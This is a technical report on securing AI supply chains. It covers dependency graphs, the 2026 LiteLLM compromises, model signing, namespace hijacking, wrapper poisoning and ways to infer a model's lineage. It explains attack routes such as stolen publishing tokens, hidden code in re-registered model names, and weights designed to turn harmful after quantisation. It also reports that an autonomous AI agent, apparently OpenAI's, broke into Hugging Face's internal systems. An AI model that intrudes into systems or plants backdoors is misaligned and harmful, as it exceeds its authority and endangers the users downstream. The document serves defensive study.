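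| Part | Exposure | Credentials within reach | Version | Who can publish it | Substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security scanner | 12 | Those used to release all twelve systems | Newest at every build | An outside project | Several |
| Gateway library | 10 | Keys for every model provider | Newest at every build | A small team | Several |
| Machine-learning framework | 6 | Those of the systems that include it | Pinned | A large project | None without major rewriting |
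| Small classifier | 3 | Those of the server that loads its pickle file | Pinned to a commit | One person of unknown identity | Easy to find |

Multiplying the columns into one risk score would require guessing the weights, and a reader couldn't tell from the score which problem to fix. The table is enough to show where to start. The scanner and the gateway library both have high exposure, valuable credentials and versions that change without anyone deciding to change them. The framework is the hardest to replace, so the company should watch it closely, but it has less to fix today.

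### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 involved a scanner and a gateway library with nearly the same weaknesses. The scanner was Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. On 19 March, attackers who had obtained credentials for the project published a malicious version. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reconstructs what followed. The project's normal release process distributed the malicious version to container registries and as Linux packages. The attackers also targeted the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build pipelines, redirecting 76 of its 77 version labels to malicious code. Because a label is a pointer that its owner can move, a pipeline set to use a particular label could still receive the malware.

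The malware collected credentials from the pipelines that ran it. Some of these credentials belonged to people who published their own software, and the attackers used them to publish more malware. Within three days they had reached more than 40 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. They reached tools from Checkmarx, another security firm, on 23 March and LiteLLM on 24 March.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three conditions that let Trivy, the scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline, compromise LiteLLM. The pipeline did not pin Trivy's version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries. Trivy could therefore read publishing credentials that a scanner does not need.

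According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the pipeline installed Trivy from a Linux package archive, which fits Datadog's account of how the malicious version spread. LiteLLM describes the whole chain as its current understanding, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states as fact that the token leaked through Trivy. No rival explanation has much support. LiteLLM first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, but a stolen publishing token would look much the same from outside.

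The attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI, starting at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. They did not need to touch LiteLLM's source code or its pipeline again. The two releases also reached people through other packages. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* lists six well-known ones that rely on LiteLLM: CrewAI, DSPy, Opik, Browser-Use, MLflow and OpenHands. These do the same job as the agent framework and the evaluation tool in the fictional fleet.

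The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the proxy server. In 1.82.8 it also ran whenever Python started, so a machine could lose its credentials even if a framework had installed LiteLLM for a feature that nobody used. A company can reasonably give low priority to most flaws in packages that it installs but never runs, but with 1.82.8 an "includes" arrow in the graph was enough to indicate a serious risk.

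LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build pinned the packages that went into it. A company that used the image and a company that installed the package from PyPI both had LiteLLM, but only the second was at risk. The image and the package should therefore be separate nodes in the graph.

### How long the malicious versions were available

The figure of about 40 minutes comes from LiteLLM, and many accounts repeat it or something close to it. PyPI's timeline shows 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine followed 1 hour and 12 minutes later. PyPI is the better source because it carried out the quarantine and holds the records.

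The download counts also support PyPI's account. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 1,700 installs a minute, or some 68,000 in 40 minutes. The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads, well above what 40 minutes of ordinary traffic would produce even if every install had fetched one of them. Over the longer window, the same count implies that 40–50% of installs were unpinned and took the newest release, as PyPI estimates.

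The 119,000 downloads do not correspond to 119,000 victims, because automated builds install the same package repeatedly and one company may account for hundreds of downloads. A company checking its own records should look at a still longer period, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, which LiteLLM uses in its advice to users. By the end of that period, LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages.

The quarantine might have come much later. Mozilla.ai's article cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that people noticed the malware only because a bug in it crashed a machine.

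### What a package list would have shown

A company with an ordinary package list for each of its products would have seen part of this chain.

| Arrow | On an ordinary package list? |
| --- | --- |
| A product includes LiteLLM because its developers asked for it | Yes |
| A product includes an agent framework, which includes LiteLLM | Only if the list covers transitive dependencies |
| The company's build machines and laptops include LiteLLM | Usually not, because the list describes products |
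| LiteLLM was built with Trivy | No, because the released package does not contain Trivy |
| The Trivy step could read LiteLLM's publishing token | No, because this is a setting of LiteLLM's pipeline |

On the day of an incident, the first two rows let a company find its affected products in minutes, which is a good reason to keep the list. The third row is easy to forget. Datadog Security Labs advises looking for the malicious versions on every server, container, build job and developer workstation. In the formula, S should include those machines whenever the danger is malware that steals credentials, since a laptop may hold more valuable credentials than any product.

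Timing causes another gap. Suppose one of the company's builds installed version 1.82.8 at noon, and the next day's build installed a clean version. A list made after the second build would show only the clean version, although the attackers already had the credentials. A list can also miss a malicious version installed after its last update, so Datadog suggest extending the search to services recorded as using 1.82.6, the last clean version before the attack. Old inventories and build logs are the best evidence of what a system contained at a given hour. LiteLLM circulated scripts that search build job logs for the two versions.

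The last two rows would have helped before the attack. When the news about Trivy broke, a company that knew LiteLLM used it could have frozen its version of LiteLLM and waited. An open-source project's pipeline settings are often public, so a company could have looked for this dependency. But few companies could read the settings of several hundred packages and keep up with the changes, so it makes more sense to check the handful of parts with the highest exposure and the most valuable credentials.

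### Build tools, and whatever else can change a part

The easiest way to add build tools to the graph is to make the build pipeline a node. Each product gets a "built with" arrow to the pipeline, and the pipeline gets an "includes" arrow to every tool it runs. Next to each tool, the company notes whether it pins the tool's version and which credentials the tool can read while running.

The notes on credentials show what to change. After March, LiteLLM began splitting its pipeline into four isolated environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. With this separation, a malicious scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials, though it could still falsify its own results. LiteLLM also planned to replace its permanent credentials with ones that expire quickly.

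These changes did not prevent the second compromise, in October, because it took a different route. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a configuration file that someone at LiteLLM put in a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for running coding agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The attacker found a token there that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control over all the organisation's repositories. On 21 October the attacker used LiteLLM's own pipeline to build and publish the malicious release.

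None of the five arrow types would have led from LiteLLM to that platform, because LiteLLM did not include or call it and the pipeline did not use it to build anything. The platform mattered only because it held a token that let its holder rewrite LiteLLM. A thorough map therefore needs a sixth arrow type, "changeable from", which runs from a part to every system or account that holds credentials to alter it. If LiteLLM had drawn one, the reverse search would have given this neglected experiment an exposure as high as LiteLLM's. A customer can rarely draw these arrows for outside parts, but it can draw them for its own systems. A list of which accounts and services can write to each repository is a good start.

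The October attack also tests how much the number of publishers matters. LiteLLM required two engineers to start and approve a release, and the attacker got round this by stealing tokens from two engineers. A few days earlier, LiteLLM had suspended a stricter rule that the approval had to come from a device in its office, though Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have removed that rule anyway. But too few people had the access needed for the cleanup. PyPI had frozen the malicious release by 13:23 UTC, but the container images stayed up for almost another hour while the team woke the people who could remove them.

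### The hub as a shared dependency

Most inventories list models from a hub but not the hub itself. Anyone who controlled the hub could replace the files of any model on it, so each of those models also has an arrow to the hub. For a company with several open-weight models, the hub may have a higher exposure than any one of them. The hub's exposure is easy to compute from the PURLs because each one that begins with `pkg:huggingface/` represents an arrow to Hugging Face, just as each one that begins with `pkg:pypi/` represents an arrow to PyPI.

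In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous AI agent, and Moon's *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (2026) reports that the agent was OpenAI's. The hub processes the files its users upload, so it also depends on those files, and a malicious dataset can endanger people who never download it.

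The intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps. It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. These are the company's own findings, published within days of discovering the breach. A customer can partly check the findings about models by downloading again a commit that it recorded before July and comparing the file hashes.

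The effect of a future intrusion depends on when the company fetches its models. If its inference servers download the chat model from the hub each time they start, customers could be getting answers from a replaced file the same day, and an outage at the hub could keep the servers from starting at all. If the servers load a copy that the company keeps, the hub can affect them only when somebody downloads a new version.

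## Checking what a publisher says about a model's origin

Most of the "derived from" arrows in a dependency graph rely on what the publisher says. The kitchen-appliance company can keep its own copy of the quantised chat model so that the file never changes, but it has only the community group's statement that the file came from the AI developer's base model. If that statement is wrong and the actual base model turns out to be bad, a search for models and products derived from it will miss the support assistant.

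### Where publishers name the parent

The header of a Hugging Face model card has a `base_model` field for the parent model, and Hugging Face turns the entry into a searchable tag. The parent's name may also appear elsewhere.

| Place | Form | Who or what writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model card header | `base_model: example-lab/chat-model` | The publisher, or a tool that fills in the card |
| Hub tag | `base_model:quantized:example-lab/chat-model` | The hub, from the header |
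| Adapter settings | `base_model_name_or_path` | The library that trained the adapter |
| Model configuration | `_name_or_path` | Some versions of the library that saved the model |
| Text of the card | "We fine-tuned chat-model on..." | The publisher |

The two settings files help when a publisher has left the header empty, because software usually writes them automatically. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration file of a model called rockchatbot, and the file still names Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. A leftover name is decent evidence, since nobody had much reason to plant it. But sometimes the entry is only a folder name from the publisher's own computer, and anyone can edit the file.

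Publishers can leave out any of these entries. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can also lie, because nobody has to attach proof to a model card. Even a true entry normally names the parent without a commit, so it does not show which release of the parent the model came from.

### How much of the family tree is missing

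Researchers who want a lineage graph of the whole hub combine these sources. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 2,556,240 models in February 2026. They looked for each model's parent first in its tags, then in its adapter settings, then in its card's fields, and found a usable one for 750,495 models, or 29%. Some of the other 1.8 million are originals with no parent, but the metadata cannot show how many.

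After cleaning, the graph contained 29,362 separate families, the largest with 299,490 models. Some are probably separate only because one empty field left a branch with no link to its ancestor.

Taking the first available answer is sensible in a study of millions of models, but a company checking a single model should compare all the sources. If the tag lists one parent and the settings file lists another, the company should ask the publisher why.

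Ajibode and colleagues tried to predict the missing information. In their set of 317,133 language models, more than half of the entries for licence and for reuse method (such as whether someone fine-tuned, quantised or merged the parent) were empty. Their tool, SemFin, uses a model's tags and its configuration file, which the popular Transformers library needs to load the model. It uses only the names of the settings in the file, not their values, because people add and remove settings in regular ways when they adapt a model. Derivatives tend to lose general text-generation settings such as `temperature` and to gain settings for a particular task or for quantisation.

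SemFin uses these patterns to predict five fields: licence, reuse method, task, model type and training library. It predicted the model type correctly 97.7% of the time and the task 91.3% of the time. Earlier methods inferred the fields from related models, and could not fill in some fields for up to 16.6% of models.

SemFin adds predicted labels to links that the hub already records, but it does not predict the parent. With these labels, Ajibode and colleagues could trace 131,788 derivation chains by reuse method, up from 31,795. Their headline figure of 75.9% is the share of the final total that was new. Predictions like these can help a company decide which models to examine first, but they are weak evidence about any single model. A predicted licence grants no permission, and a predicted value in an inventory needs to be marked as a guess.

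### Reading the card as a way to find the parent

HuggingBench, a set of tests built from Hugging Face's records, includes the harder task of naming a model's parent. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, measured how much of this task a program could solve by reading the model card. The test covers 2,055 links between derived models and their parents, 94% of them fine-tunes. The benchmark's files leave out the card header, where the `base_model` field would be, but keep the rest of the card. Podstawski's program, which required no training, picked out every model name in the text and ranked the names in order of appearance.

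The program was compared with TransE, a trained method that does not use the model card. TransE learns a position for every item in the graph, so that the step from a model to its parent has roughly the same length and direction for every model. To guess an unknown parent, it adds that step to the model's position and ranks models by how close they are to the resulting point.

The test scores both methods by mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

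`MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + ... + 1/rank_N)`

N is the number of test cases, and each rank is the position of the true parent in the method's list. For each test case, a method scores 1 if the true parent is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/10 if it is tenth, and 0 if it is not on the list.

Card reading and TransE scored almost the same, at 0.542 and 0.549. The card named the right parent in 54.3% of cases, nearly always as the first model in the text, and card reading scored zero in the rest. TransE ranked the parent first in only 44.2% of cases but got partial credit when it ranked the parent close to first. When Podstawski ranked the card's names first and TransE's guesses after them, the score rose to 0.831, so TransE often finds the parent when card reading misses it.

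Someone who finds the `base_model` field empty should read the card before trying more complex methods. For researchers, a good score on this test may partly show that a method is good at reading cards. The benchmark can't show whether the cards are true, because it takes its correct answers from the hub's own records. If a publisher named the same false parent in the header and the text, a method that read the card would be marked correct. The test also leaves out models with no declared parent, which are the ones a company most needs help with.

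Podstawski found another problem that anyone joining lineage records should guard against. In three of the benchmark's four graphs for a separate task, recommending models to users, the same items had different numbers in different files. Every file passed its own checks, but in two of the graphs, none of the 767,927 item references pointed to the right item. Comparing the names on both sides of the join exposes this mistake in seconds.

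### Training data and hosted models

When a publisher has released a model's training data, a buyer can search it for personal information, check its licences and record its hash. Such releases have become less common. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2025, for the first time, models with open weights but undisclosed training data had more downloads than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Even a published dataset does not prove that the model was trained on that data alone.

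Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a partial remedy for developers who want to keep their data private. During training, the developer computes a short value, called a commitment, from the list of everything in the training set, and publishes that value. Later the developer can prove that a particular item was or was not on the list without revealing the rest. If someone discovers a poisoned dataset, a customer could ask the developer to prove whether it was on the list.

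However, the developer could have left the dataset off the list. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove that training on exactly the listed data produced the model's weights. Some methods can do this if the developer gives the whole training set to the person checking. Others keep the data secret but need very large proofs or a lot of computing. In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of none of these that had scaled to large models.

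For the hosted model, the company has no weights to check either. An encrypted connection shows that the answer came from the provider's server, but not which model produced it. Some hardware can sign a statement of which program it ran on which inputs. This would give customers evidence of which model they were using if providers offered it. Otherwise, customers have to rely on the provider's documentation and the terms of the contract.

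### Account names that change hands

Even an accurate name can come to refer to a different model. A model's full name on Hugging Face combines an account name and a model name, as in "example-lab/chat-model". According to *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, anyone can register the name of a deleted account. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old model's name, and programs that request the model by name alone will receive the new owner's files.

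The risk is harder to notice after a takeover or merger. Suppose a firm moves its models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names to the new ones, so customers' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the programs download the stranger's model without interruption.

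Saraf and Balassiano found models from deleted accounts still in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues. For each catalogue, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing hidden code. Deploying the model gave them access to the environment where the cloud service ran it. Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks such models. Hugging Face does not appear to have announced a change to its rules, so in December 2026 it is safest to assume the risk remains. GitHub's *Username reference* describes a stricter policy for some names. When a user renames an account, GitHub permanently retires the old name of any public container image with more than 5,000 downloads.

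The commit hash in the company's PURL for its classifier gives good protection here, because a stranger's new repository would not contain that commit. The download would fail and somebody would investigate. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reports two more of the researchers' suggestions: keeping a copy of each model in storage that the company controls, and searching the company's code for model names, which can be easy to miss in default settings and comments.

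### Signing a model, step by step

A hash can show that two files are identical, but the company needs a trustworthy source for the hash it compares against. If the hash is posted on the same hub page as the model, someone who can replace one can probably replace the other. A digital signature connects the hash to an identity. The publisher creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

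Having to look after private keys has put publishers off signing their models. Hugging Face lets them sign their commits with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research finding that fewer than 2% of models have such signatures. They propose Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, which removes the need to store a key.

1. The publisher's computer calculates one hash for the whole model. It goes through the files in alphabetical order and splits very large ones into chunks of a gigabyte, which makes hashing faster.
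2. The publisher logs in through a service such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming who they are.
3. The computer creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate linking the key to the publisher's identity, typically valid for about ten minutes.
4. The computer signs the hash with the private key, which it will not need again.
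5. It sends the signature and certificate to a public log to which people can add entries but from which they cannot remove them. The log returns a proof that it contains the new entry.
6. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof alongside the model.

To check the model, a user's computer recalculates the hash and tests it against the signature, certificate and proof. It also compares the identity in the certificate with the one the user expects, because an impostor can upload a fake Llama model with a valid signature under another name. The user therefore has to find out beforehand which identity the real publisher signs with.

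A publisher who checks the log can find entries that a thief signed in the publisher's name, although the log does not prevent the thief from signing them. The log also helps users confirm that they have the same version as everyone else.

The time it takes to sign and check a model is a minor obstacle. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed an 8-billion-weight Llama model in about 1.5 seconds on a powerful server. The largest model they tried, with 405 billion weights and 2.3 terabytes of files, took 32 minutes. Checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time.

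The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has turned this work into a standard format, OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature that covers a list of files and their hashes. The list can include weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets, and a change to any listed file makes the check fail. Companies that already manage their own keys can use those instead of Sigstore.

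Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's model hub, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. In an episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the working group's leader, Mihai Maruseac, says Kaggle also verifies the signatures. He hopes machine-learning frameworks will one day reject any model whose signature fails verification. For now, a company that wants this protection has to verify the signature itself before loading a model.

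Automatic signing is convenient, but it can make the signature only as trustworthy as the hub account. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. If a hub signed whatever arrived with a valid token, someone who stole a token could get a valid signature. If certificates identified publishers by account name alone, a stranger who registered a deleted name could sign as its previous owner.

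### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled a particular identity released exactly these bytes. It does not show that the model came from the parent named on its card, or that its training was free of interference. ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training process, and a developer that failed to notice such interference would sign the damaged weights in good faith.

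An AI developer's signature covers the original weights, but the support assistant runs the community group's quantised file, which has different bytes. The group could sign its own file, but it could do that even if it had planted a backdoor. To confirm that the file came from the original weights, somebody has to quantise them again in the same way and check that the hashes match.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded all the information needed to repeat the quantisation exactly. They usually omitted the software environment the publisher used, for which the format has no field. The environment matters because some compilers round a number between a multiplication and an addition, while others round only at the end. This small difference can change the stored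 weights, and then the hashes do not match.

Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. When they added the compiler's rounding setting and, for some models, the exact precision used to store each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight quantised files bit for bit on a standard type of processor. Publishers could make such checks much easier by using a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform tested, with almost no loss of quality.

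A matching hash would still not prove that the model is safe. An attacker can design original weights that behave well until somebody quantises them, and an honest quantisation then produces a harmful model with the expected hash.

A simpler option is for the company to download the developer's signed weights and quantise them itself. Quantising takes far less computing than training, and the company would then know first-hand that the quantised model came from those weights.

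### Attestations and TAIBOM

An attestation is a signed statement about a file, for example that someone made model B by quantising model A. OpenSSF plans to add attestations to version 2 of its format. The current format allows one statement per file, so a model with a long history could need dozens of extra files. The working group has considered a single document with one statement on each line, but someone could then hide a statement by deleting its line.

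An attestation proves only that the signer made the statement, so its value depends on the signer's basis for making it. An attestation from the build service that quantised the model is first-hand evidence of that step. If a publisher signs a claim copied from the model card, the signature adds very little evidence that the claim is true.

The most thorough proposal is the Trusted AI Bill of Materials, which Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues describe in *TAIBOM*. It gives every dataset, piece of code, settings file and set of weights its own signed record with a hash and a version, and links each record to the ones it came from. A reader can start from the deployed system and trace its weights back to the training data and software. If someone later reports a flaw in a library, the links identify both the models trained with it and the systems that run it now. SPDX can already link a model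 to its training data, so the signatures are the more important addition.

Safronov and colleagues list data poisoning among the problems their records help detect. A hash reveals changes made after the signature, but a dataset poisoned before its owner signed it will pass every check. They acknowledge that "trusted", as they use the word, does not mean secure. They also have no procedure yet for withdrawing an attestation when a component turns out to be bad, which a company would need during an incident.

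Very large datasets are also hard to check because hashing petabytes of data takes a long time. Safronov and colleagues suggest checking a sample, but a sample can easily miss a small change. If an attacker alters 100 blocks out of a million, checking 100 random blocks has about a 1% chance of finding an altered one. Raising that chance to 95% requires checking about 30,000 blocks.

### Code and settings around the weights

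Signing only the weights also leaves out files that shape what users see. One is the wrapper, the code that puts a user's question into a prompt and tidies up the model's answer. Another is the separate file from which the wrapper usually reads its settings. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered both files without touching the weights. Each file looked harmless on its own, but together they changed the answers.

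The experiment covered fifteen models, including some available only through an API, and used harmless changes such as adding a visible banner. On the five models in the main test, the change took effect in 91–100% of cases without defences. When the weights were signed but the wrapper and settings were not, it still took effect in 75–82% of cases. Ordinary accuracy tests would be unlikely to detect it. On one sentiment test, accuracy went from 91.3% to 90.8%.

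The demonstration is less alarming than these figures suggest, because it requires a secret value on the machine that runs the wrapper, and an outside attacker would have to put it there. Anyone who runs a stranger's wrapper has also already agreed to run that stranger's code. But the experiment shows that a model's answers can be altered even when its weights are unchanged.

A signature over the whole bundle, including the wrapper and its settings, blocks the attack when someone alters a trusted publisher's files. It does not protect against a malicious publisher, who would sign the altered bundle.

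The company can sign a bundle of its own so that it doesn't depend entirely on outside signatures. For the support assistant, the bundle would contain the chat model's weights, configuration and tokenizer, the prompt, and the code that formats the answers. The company would sign it after testing, and the inference server would not start if any file had changed. For the hosted model, the company can sign only the prompt and the code around it. A prompt edit would then need a new signature before going live, and the company could update its inventory each time it signs.

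## Inferring a model's ancestry from the model itself

Signatures and attestations help only when a publisher has made them. Many publishers leave the base-model field empty, and for its small classifier, the company has only an unchecked statement that the model came from "a small English language model". A derivative usually still keeps measurable traces of its parent, because fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly. A tester's access to the model determines which traces they can look for.

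| What the tester can obtain | Where this applies in the support assistant | What current methods can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Small classifier and quantised chat model | Whether two models are related and, with extra clues, which came first |
| The text that the model writes | Chat model and hosted model | Whether two models are probably related |
| The probability that the model gives to a text the tester supplies | Chat model; the hosted model only if its API offers this | Which model came from which, if the tester knows the tasks they were trained on |

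### Comparing the weights

Two models trained from different random starting points end up with very different weights, even if they have the same architecture. But a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) introduces MoTHer, which uses this difference to work out the family trees of a collection of unlabelled models.

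1. MoTHer measures the distance between every two models. It treats each layer's weights as a point in space, takes the straight-line distance between the two points, and averages over the layers. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of links separating two models.
2. It sorts the models into families by distance.
3. It estimates which of two related models is the parent. Distance is the same in both directions, so this step uses kurtosis, a measure of how many weights lie unusually far from the average.
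4. It gives each possible arrow a cost, which is the distance plus a penalty if the kurtosis suggests the opposite direction. A standard algorithm, Chu–Liu/Edmonds, then finds the cheapest tree in which every model except the root has exactly one parent.

For a layer with weights w and mean weight μ, the kurtosis is

`kurtosis = mean of (w − μ)⁴ / (mean of (w − μ)²)²`

Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each weight's distance from the mean, so a few extreme weights count heavily. Horwitz and colleagues found that it rises during broad, general training and falls when a model specialises in a narrow task. If one of two models was fine-tuned from the other, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore more likely to be the parent. The reason is uncertain, but they suggest that a narrow task needs less varied weights.

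MoTHer's developers tested it on more than 500 image-recognition models that they had trained themselves. A link counted as correct only if both the parent and the direction were right. Accuracy was 94% for fully fine-tuned models, 96–100% for models with adapters, and 83% for a mixture of the two. On a larger tree of 121 models in five generations, it was 79%. Quantising half the models lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

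MoTHer also correctly placed four of five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. But these versions came from further general training, so the researchers had to reverse the kurtosis rule. A tester who doesn't know which kind of training took place could mistake a parent model for its child.

The company only needs to know whether its classifier is related to the parent named on the card, which is easier than rebuilding a whole tree. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) offers a test for this kind of question. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of interchangeable units, whose order depends on the random start of training and doesn't change during fine-tuning. The test pairs each unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other and checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models. If the models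 are unrelated, every order is equally likely, so one can calculate the exact probability that chance alone would produce a match at least this good, called the p-value.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. It detected all 69 related pairs, even though one model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) starting from its parent's weights. The p-values for these pairs were too small for a computer's usual number format. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2-70B. It correctly found no relation between two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

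The test cannot distinguish a parent from a child or a sibling. It also treats a distilled model, one trained from scratch on another model's answers, as unrelated to its teacher. Their weights are unrelated, but the distilled model may still have learned unwanted behavior from those answers.

On a hub, upload dates are a simpler way than kurtosis to tell which of two related models is the parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) examined over 400,000 documented relationships on Hugging Face and found that the parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of them. Dates can mislead when someone deletes a model and uploads it again. For the classifier, a tiny p-value and an earlier date for the named parent would be good evidence that the card names the right parent.

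The quantised chat model is even easier to trace. The company can convert the model's weights back to full precision and compare them with the developer's originals. The two sets should differ only by rounding. A close match would confirm the parent, but it would not rule out a small deliberate change hidden among the rounding errors.

### Comparing the answers

When the weights are unavailable, a tester can send two models the same prompts and compare the outputs. Some agreement is inevitable, since nearly every language model will continue "To be or not to" with "be". It is hard to decide how much agreement is too much to be coincidence.

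Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the suspected parent with a set of control models, which have similar abilities but are known not to be ancestors. The tester sends all the models the same random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to predict, and records only the first token of each answer. For the suspected parent f and the model under test g,

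`agreement(f, g) = prompts with the same first token / all prompts`

The tester calculates the same fraction for g and each control. A z-test, a standard way of comparing two proportions, then gives a p-value for each control. If f agrees with g significantly more often than every control does, the tester concludes that g came from f.

Making many comparisons increases the risk that one will look significant by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni correction compensates by setting stricter limits on the p-values. With ten controls and an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. If any p-value exceeds its limit, the test fails to establish a parent.

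Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections totalling more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion weights each. In one test, they did not name a suspected parent, so the program had to pick one from all the pretrained models in the collection. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents it named were right (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real relationships (recall). When they named a suspected parent, precision was close to 100%.

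Sending more prompts found more of the real relationships but slightly lowered precision, because larger samples also reveal weaker similarities, some of which come from similar training data rather than shared ancestry. The correction controls errors due to chance, but it doesn't prevent false matches between unrelated models that really are alike.

Results also depend heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included specialised medical and coding models. A tester who compares two medical models against general-purpose controls may mistake shared subject matter for shared ancestry.

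A later study, *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), retested the method on 770 pairs of models and found a more serious practical weakness. It measured the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The chance was 0.988 when every model received the bare prompt, but 0.556 when chat models received it in their usual format, with markers around each message. Companies normally reach a hosted model through a chat format they cannot switch off, so the test may be almost useless for the support assistant's hosted model.

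Zhang and colleagues propose Stemma as an alternative. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong firmly and consistently, and that an unrelated model does not get wrong in the same way. A derivative tends to repeat its parent's mistakes whatever the format. In one example, a related model gave the source's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so for 10. Stemma scored 0.967 on the 770 pairs. At a threshold that would falsely flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of the related ones. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the only basis for an accusation.

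### Family trees from outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrow a method from genetics to arrange many models in one tree. They treat a prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. PhyloLM sends a model 128 prompts, 32 times each, and records how often each continuation appears. Because models split text into tokens differently, it compares the first four characters. The similarity of models A and B is

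`S(A, B) = Σ P_A(t|c) × P_B(t|c) / √(Σ P_A(t|c)² × Σ P_B(t|c)²)`

where P_A(t|c) is the share of model A's answers to prompt c that begin with t, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. Identical models have a similarity of 1. PhyloLM turns similarity into distance by taking −log S, then uses a method called neighbour joining to build the tree, merging close pairs step by step.

Yax and colleagues applied PhyloLM to 111 open and 45 closed models, and it mostly grouped them by family. They also chose five Mistral-family models with public histories, none of which was an ancestor of another. PhyloLM recovered the branching correctly from mathematical prompts. With programming prompts, it got the branches right but misplaced the root.

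PhyloLM's trees show which models are close but not which came from which, because they put ancestors at the tips alongside their descendants. Biologists' trees have living species at the tips and extinct ancestors at the forks, but on a model hub the ancestors are still available. Closeness can also have causes other than descent. The OPT, Pythia and Falcon families partly overlapped in the tree, probably because all three had trained on versions of the same web crawl.

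A newer method also has trouble sorting a whole set of models into families. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assigned each of 163 models to its nearest neighbour's family and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. When it divided all the models into 19 groups at once, the groups matched the real families only weakly.

### Why direction matters

Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a model on the hub, and a test shows that the model is related to the company's chat model. If the chat model descends from the backdoored model, it may have inherited the backdoor. If the backdoored model descends from the chat model, the backdoor may have arrived later and the company may be safe. If the two are siblings, the risk depends on whether their common parent already had the backdoor. With only an undirected link, the company would have to treat all three cases alike.

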